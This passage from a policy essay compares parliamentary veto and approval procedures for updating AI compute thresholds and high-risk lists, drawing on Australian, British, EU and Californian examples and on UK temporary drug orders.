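An increase that takes effect before scrutiny lets developers release models without testing in the meantime. If B's developer expects a veto, it has a strong incentive to release its model quickly. Once it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, the Senate cannot recall them by restoring the old threshold, and a duty to test models "on the market" would apply only after people already have copies.

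Vetoing a reduction in the threshold mostly wastes money. C's developer has paid for tests that the rules no longer require, but the tests may still have found something useful, and the public is no less safe than before the reduction. The cost matters, particularly to a small company, but it is easier to estimate, and the government could in principle compensate the developer.

Approval in advance has the opposite problem. It works well for the increase, since B and C stay under the testing duty until both British Houses have voted or the EU's objection period has ended. For the reduction, it delays the testing duty by 50 to 184 days. Because the draft is public, B's and C's developers know that testing is coming and can release their models first. A US-style wait creates the same problem for 60 days. The EU can partly address it by designating an individual model, and Britain's made affirmative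 procedure avoids the delay altogether.

A company can usually restart a delayed release, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. So if a legislature had to choose, it should want a vote before an increase in the threshold takes effect and be more willing to accept a vote after a reduction. There are exceptions. A mistaken reduction could do lasting damage if a small company abandoned a model or ran out of money before the legislature vetoed it. An increase can be urgent if the old threshold covers so many harmless models that testers have no time for the dangerous ones.

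### Adding hiring software to a high-risk list

The EU treats many hiring systems as high-risk. Suppose another country has a similar high-risk list that omits them, and its minister adds software that sorts job applications. Employers and their suppliers would then have to assess the software for bias, keep records and let a person review contested rejections.

The procedures take as many days as before, but delay affects the high-risk list differently. Whether hiring software is on the list does not depend on growth, so g is irrelevant. If employers use the software on 10,000 applications a day, a 73-day approval leaves 730,000 applications outside the new rules, and a 184-day objection period leaves about 1.8 million. Each extra day adds about the same number, whereas the error in a compute threshold grows faster the longer it goes uncorrected.

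Employers would also need months to prepare under any of the procedures. A minister using Australian disallowance would probably delay the start, as the eSafety Commissioner did with the 2024 standard, so the quickest procedure would lose most of its advantage. If the minister delayed the start until the disallowance period ended, the Australian and European procedures would differ mainly in who could block the change and how many votes they needed.

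Members of a legislature are much better equipped for this decision, because the disagreement would be plainly political and parliaments exist to settle such disagreements. Members can form a view on whether a rejected job applicant should get an explanation without knowing how much compute was used to train the CV sorter. Unions, employers and disability groups would write to them, and nearly all members have constituents who have applied for jobs.

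Legislators would probably want to amend the hiring entry, for example by exempting employers with fewer than 50 staff. None of the procedures for executive rules would let them. But the Australian Senate could strike out the hiring entry alone, whereas the British Houses and the European Parliament would have to reject the entire instrument.

The Senate would have time for such a debate. In March 2026 the Australian government changed its list of services exempt from the under-16 social media ban. The amending rules reached the Senate on 30 March. Under its calendar, senators had until 12 August, 135 days later, to give notice of a motion to disallow them.

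A late veto would also be less disruptive than for a compute threshold. Employers that had checked their software could keep using the results, and those that had ignored the rule could still be liable for what they did while it was in force. In Britain, an applicant who had already asked for a human review would have a good argument for keeping that right, because the Interpretation Act also preserves accrued rights. Harm from the software would come mostly from repeated use, so restoring a protection that had been removed would help future applicants, though it would not get anyone the job they had missed in the meantime.

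For these reasons the vetoes seem better suited to lists than to thresholds. The EU's four vetoes over money laundering all concerned a list.

### Where the procedures fail

Under disallowance, an update can take effect before parliament scrutinises it. In a small but clear example from Australia in 2015, Ting Wei had to pay a new court fee before the Senate ended it. If an update to an AI threshold took effect the same way, a model could be released without testing before parliament acted. Defenders of disallowance can rightly reply that immediate effect is only a default and that ministers sometimes need it. But the minister ordinarily chooses the start date, and may be the one who wants the update to apply quickly.

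**Delay.** The American waiting period kept Apple's Power Mac G4 above the export limit for months after the President had decided to raise it. But legislatures often cause only a small part of the delay. Parliament accounted for 70 of the 364 days that Britain's online safety thresholds took.

**All-or-nothing votes.** Peers criticised Britain's online safety thresholds but approved them, because they could not amend them and rejection would have left no thresholds at all. A reasonable defence of all-or-nothing votes is that somebody must be responsible for the final text. If a House could change a compute threshold to 3 × 10^25, members might bargain their way to a number that nobody had evidence for. This defence is less convincing for a high-risk list, since removing one entry seldom requires new technical work.

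Vetoing an update can bring back an outdated threshold. The European Parliament's vetoes kept Guyana on the EU's money laundering list until 2020, though members had no particular objection to removing it. A revived compute threshold would go out of date faster than that list did. Even so, an old number may be better than none, which is what Australian senators faced over the Medicare rebate in 2009. The old number also gives the executive a reason to return with a better proposal, if the executive dislikes the old number more than parliament does.

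The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25, and Parliament and the Council have had no delegated act to reject. A legislature can always change the threshold with a new law, but the EU's Digital Omnibus did not. Australia's rule that instruments expire after ten years would eventually prompt a decision, but the regulation that exempts instruments from disallowance also exempts some from this rule (Federal Register of Legislation).

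A parliament with limited technical capacity could overlook an important change to a compute threshold. On 23 March 2026, the Australian Senate received more than 50 disallowable instruments, including an exemption for a balloon festival in Canberra, a legal value for the density of water and rules on emergency braking in cars (Parliament of Australia). A threshold change from 10^25 to 10^26 would have been one more item among them. If someone recognised its importance only after the notice period had ended, the Senate could not have extended the period (Parliament of Australia).

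Legislators can ask whether the executive's reasons support its threshold without calculating the right one themselves, as members of the European Parliament did with the country list and GAO did with computer exports. This works well when the reasons are public and an independent body has time to check them. GAO did not have that time for its later reviews.

Rules can be put into forms that Parliament cannot veto. The Australian Senate's vote against age checks on search engines had no legal effect because the checks were in a registered code. Another such form is the notifiable instrument, which goes on the Federal Register but not through the disallowance process. Senator Dean Smith, discussing a committee's concerns about a bill with broad spending powers, complained that such instruments "leave Parliament with limited capacity for oversight".

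Regulators can reply that codes and guidelines are quick to correct, and that guidelines do not bind a court. Quick correction is a serious advantage for a technical figure that may need changing twice a year. But the problem is likely to grow, because the faster the figure goes out of date, the stronger the regulator's practical case for keeping it in a document that parliament cannot veto.

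## Changes that would fit the procedures to technical thresholds

British drug law has already dealt with people evading a technical list. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans drugs by naming them or describing their chemical families. By 2010, chemists were making small changes to banned drugs and selling the results as "legal highs", often before the government could add them to the list. In 2011 Parliament let ministers act faster by making temporary class drug orders.

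### Drug bans that last a year

Before making an order, the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an independent expert body, or have its recommendation. The order can take effect before any vote, as under the made affirmative procedure, but lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days. It makes importing, producing or supplying the drug a crime for up to 12 months, but not possessing it. According to the government's *Temporary class drug factsheet*, the temporary ban gives the council time to prepare full advice.

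Ministers made at least seven of these orders between 2012 and 2016, covering four groups of drugs:

| Drugs | Orders took effect | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Methoxetamine and related compounds | April 2012 | February 2013 |
| NBOMe and "Benzo Fury" compounds | June 2013 | June 2014 |
| Compounds related to methylphenidate (Ritalin) | April 2015, June 2015 and June 2016 | May 2017 |
| Methiopropamine, a stimulant | November 2015 and November 2016 | November 2017 |

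The orders were quick, and the experts usually finished their work in time. In 2016 the government considered letting orders run for 24 months, but the council advised that 12 months had been enough in all but one case. Methiopropamine became another exception that November, when ministers renewed its ban so that the council could gather more evidence (Hansard, 2017). The temporary ban on the methylphenidate compounds lasted just over two years.

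Parliament's vote could come weeks after an order took effect. The June 2016 order had been in force for more than three weeks when a Commons committee debated it, according to Hansard (2016). The April 2015 order took effect during a general election campaign, when there was no Parliament to approve it and the 40-day period was not running.

A similar order could suit cases where a compute threshold must be lowered urgently. If experts found that models like B and C could help with serious cyberattacks, the minister could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP the next day. Parliament would vote within 40 days, and the experts would have a year to advise on a permanent figure. Unlike the drug law, an Act could also limit the number of renewals.

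Expiry is less useful for an increase, because B's developer could release its model untested before the year ended.

### Why Parliament moved to a general definition

Even a fast order has to name the substances it covers. In April 2015 ministers banned five methylphenidate compounds, as announced in *'Legal highs' to be banned under temporary power*, but eleven weeks later they needed a new order covering seven.

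The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 avoided this race by banning the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind. It defines a psychoactive substance as one that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. Ministers can add exemptions with the approval of both Houses, and remove the ones they have added, but they cannot remove those Parliament wrote into the Act.

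A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling legal highs openly, though street dealers had taken over some of the trade. The definition also led defendants to argue that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt as a medicine, and the Court of Appeal had to rule on the question in 2017. The government nevertheless added nitrous oxide to the old list of controlled drugs in 2023.

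An AI law could cover any model that can give serious help with a cyberattack, whatever its size. This would catch small, dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. But developers might not know whether the law covered a model until they had built and tested it. A compute threshold avoids this problem.

Many supporters of compute thresholds would therefore use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for testing every model above a threshold but restricting only those that prove dangerous. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical and warns that developers may game the threshold instead of reducing risk, and that regulators may neglect models below it. Testing would spare harmless large models from restrictions, but regulators would still need another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

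### California's two ways of updating 10^26

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have delegated a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in September 2025 and keeps the threshold in the statute.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
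| Who changes the compute figure | A state agency, with the approval of an expert board | The Legislature |
| Yearly duty, starting by 1 January 2027 | The agency must issue regulations updating the figure | The Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update it |
| What the figure should cover | Models that pose a significant risk of severe harm | Models at the frontier of AI development |
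| If nobody acts | The old figure remains | The old figure remains |

As in the EU debate, one of these aims could mean raising the threshold to follow the frontier, and the other could mean lowering it as smaller models become more dangerous.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let the agency change the compute threshold but kept the $100 million cost condition in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training model B would cost about $17 million, C about $50 million and D about $167 million. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would then have made no difference to any of them, because B and C would still have cost less than $100 million.

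In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation as thresholds at all, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not object to delegation. He also wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". The bill did require yearly updates, which makes this complaint odd, but those updates could not have replaced the compute test with another kind of test.

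An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power to answer opponents' concerns and replaced it with the department's yearly report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Legislature can ignore the report's recommendation, so the law firm BCLP went too far when it wrote in *From veto to victory* that the yearly assessment "ensures the regulation stays current".

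The California Department of Technology collected public comments until June 2026. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report and lists no reports as filed.

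On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place independent evaluators inside AI companies (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also supports a lower threshold. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) links the push for new rules to dozens of incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The bill could not move forward until January, so California had enacted no update by early December.

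When a legislature keeps the power to set the threshold, as with AB 1, its members can amend the figure, for example to 3 × 10^25. They could not do this under any of the procedures for executive rules. But a Californian law ordinarily takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. If AB 1 passes in 2027 without that majority, it will take effect 390 days after its introduction. The slowest Australian disallowance in the earlier examples took 382 days, but the new figure applied from the start.

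Another bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would delegate much more. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI developers could use for frontier research. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Congress could make both bills irrelevant. A federal discussion draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody had formally introduced it.

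### Who should update the number?

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have given some of the most detailed advice on this question. Commenting on a draft of the expert report behind SB 53, they called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They wrongly said that the final SB 1047 allowed updates to its definitions only for inflation, but their advice does not depend on this.

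Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, identified three obstacles. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and agencies may lack the necessary knowledge. They recommended naming a competent body to make updates, giving it data and experts, and letting it act between scheduled reviews when necessary. The law would limit the body's updates through a statement of purpose, which could, for example, let them cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk.

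*Training Compute Thresholds* also recommends giving the job to regulators and having them add other measures as the technology changes. California's legislators kept the job themselves. The Hansard Society takes a position in between. It generally opposes bills that leave the policy to ministers, but accepts that fast-moving fields such as AI may occasionally need them. As one safeguard, its *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) suggests putting the first set of rules in the Act and giving ministers a power to update them.

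Much of this disagreement is about the consequences of crossing the threshold. If a developer above it only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, a wrong figure wastes money or misses a model for a few months, and a regulator can reasonably correct it. If a company may not release a model above the threshold, the rule is close to a ban, and the case for a parliamentary vote is much stronger. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold to trigger further scrutiny, and delegation is easiest to defend for that use.

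### Review dates, formulas and ranges

A legislature cannot use a veto to change an old threshold that the executive leaves in place, but a fixed review date at least ensures that somebody looks at it. SB 53 requires the department to report every year even if it recommends no change, so the department has to give reasons for inaction. The EU AI Act sets no such date for its compute threshold.

The right interval depends on how much error a legislature will accept. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold drifts by a factor of k relative to the largest models in

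log k ÷ log g years.

If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a fixed threshold falls behind it by a factor of two in about five months, three in about eight months, and five between yearly reviews. More frequent reviews would keep the threshold closer to the frontier, but they would take more of officials' time and give developers less certainty.

A formula in the Act could make routine updates without an instrument:

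threshold after t years = starting threshold × g^t.

A threshold that started at 10^25 and rose fivefold each year would reach 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^26 after two. Developers could look up the figure years ahead. But if growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be four times too high by the end of the second year. Setting it at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth, would avoid this error. However, one company's enormous run could then raise the threshold enough to exempt its smaller rivals from testing.

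SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts by a formula tied to California's consumer price index. This works for money because a government department publishes the index and companies cannot easily manipulate it. Training compute has no official index, and the regulated companies hold the best data.

A formula also fixes the threshold's purpose. A threshold that rises over time suits a law about the most advanced models, but in a law about dangerous models it would exempt more of them every year.

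More simply, Parliament could let the minister choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^26, and require a new Act to go outside that range. This would address the fear of overreach, but fivefold annual growth would use up the range in about 17 months. The Act could instead limit the size of each change. For example, the minister could change the figure by up to a factor of two each year, and anything larger, such as a tenfold increase presented as a technical correction, would need a vote in both Houses.

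### Making only increases wait

An Act could let reductions in a threshold take effect immediately but delay increases until parliament has considered them, so that developers could not release untested models during the review. The drug orders are a partial precedent, since ministers used the fast power to add drugs while permanent decisions went through the slower procedure. They are not direct evidence about thresholds, because illegal drugs have no counterpart to legitimate developers with release dates to meet.

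The delay would need a time limit. In Australia, waiting for the disallowance period to end could hold up a sensible increase for more than nine months. An Act could set a shorter period in calendar days and guarantee a vote within it.

It may also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. An instrument that raised the threshold to 2 × 10^26 but began to count fine-tuning might release some developers and catch others. The safest rule would be to delay any change that releases at least one developer, though a minister might then put the stricter part in a separate instrument so that it takes effect at once.

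For a high-risk list, the same approach would let new entries take effect immediately but delay deletions until parliament had considered them. Letting new entries start immediately would often be of little use, since companies usually need months to prepare. Delaying deletions would be more valuable, because people would keep their protection in the meantime.

### Evidence and expert committees

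The Act could require the minister to publish technical evidence with each instrument, including:

- how many developers the change would add or release
- what tests have found about models between the old and new figures
- why the minister rejected an intermediate figure, such as 3 × 10^25
- when the new figure is likely to go out of date

Some of this would draw on trade secrets, but the minister could publish totals without naming companies. There would also need to be consequences for ignoring the requirement. American presidents repeatedly sent Congress incomplete reports on computer exports, and every threshold increase still went ahead.

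The Hansard Society has proposed a new Parliamentary Office for Statutory Instruments, which would analyse every instrument for both Houses of the British Parliament. If the office found that ministers had left out important information, a joint committee could delay Parliament's approval. The same committee would sort instruments, letting routine ones through quickly and sending the rest for scrutiny. In the Commons, permanent committees would replace the temporary ones, whose members may know little about the subject. The permanent committees would have their own staff and could question ministers and outside experts.

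Experts could also have a formal role before an instrument reaches parliament. The drugs council mainly advises, so a minister who disagrees with it can still decide but has to answer for the decision. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring its nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve each new threshold. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four.

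An expert veto could stop a badly reasoned change, but it could also block a good one, and voters could not remove the experts responsible. SB 1047 reserved a board seat for someone from the AI industry but barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. Such a person might have been hard to find. The pool of independent experts is small, and companies recruit from it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about implementing SB 53, had one contributor who later joined Anthropic and another who joined OpenAI. An advisory role therefore seems safer than a veto, if the advice is public.

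### Letting MPs attach conditions

The Hansard Society proposes letting MPs amend the motion to approve an instrument, but not the text of the instrument itself. The amendment would set out the concerns that the minister must address before making the instrument. If the minister proposed raising the threshold to 10^26, MPs could require the minister to keep models like C under the testing duty. The minister's lawyers would then work out the figure and the drafting.

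This would largely solve the problem of all-or-nothing votes without letting MPs negotiate an unsupported number. Peers did something similar in 2015, when they refused to consider the tax credit cuts until the government met certain conditions. But the process would take longer than a simple vote, and a government with a Commons majority could still defeat most amendments. The Society would also have ministers lay all instruments in draft except in exceptional circumstances. That would be a large change, because about two-thirds currently become law before Parliament receives them.

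Under a "think again" procedure, peers could ask the Commons to consider their concerns before an instrument is approved. The procedure resembles Lord Strathclyde's 2015 proposal and would probably replace the Lords' veto, which peers rarely use, partly because it is drastic. They might be much more willing to send back a badly explained threshold, but the Commons could still approve it unchanged.
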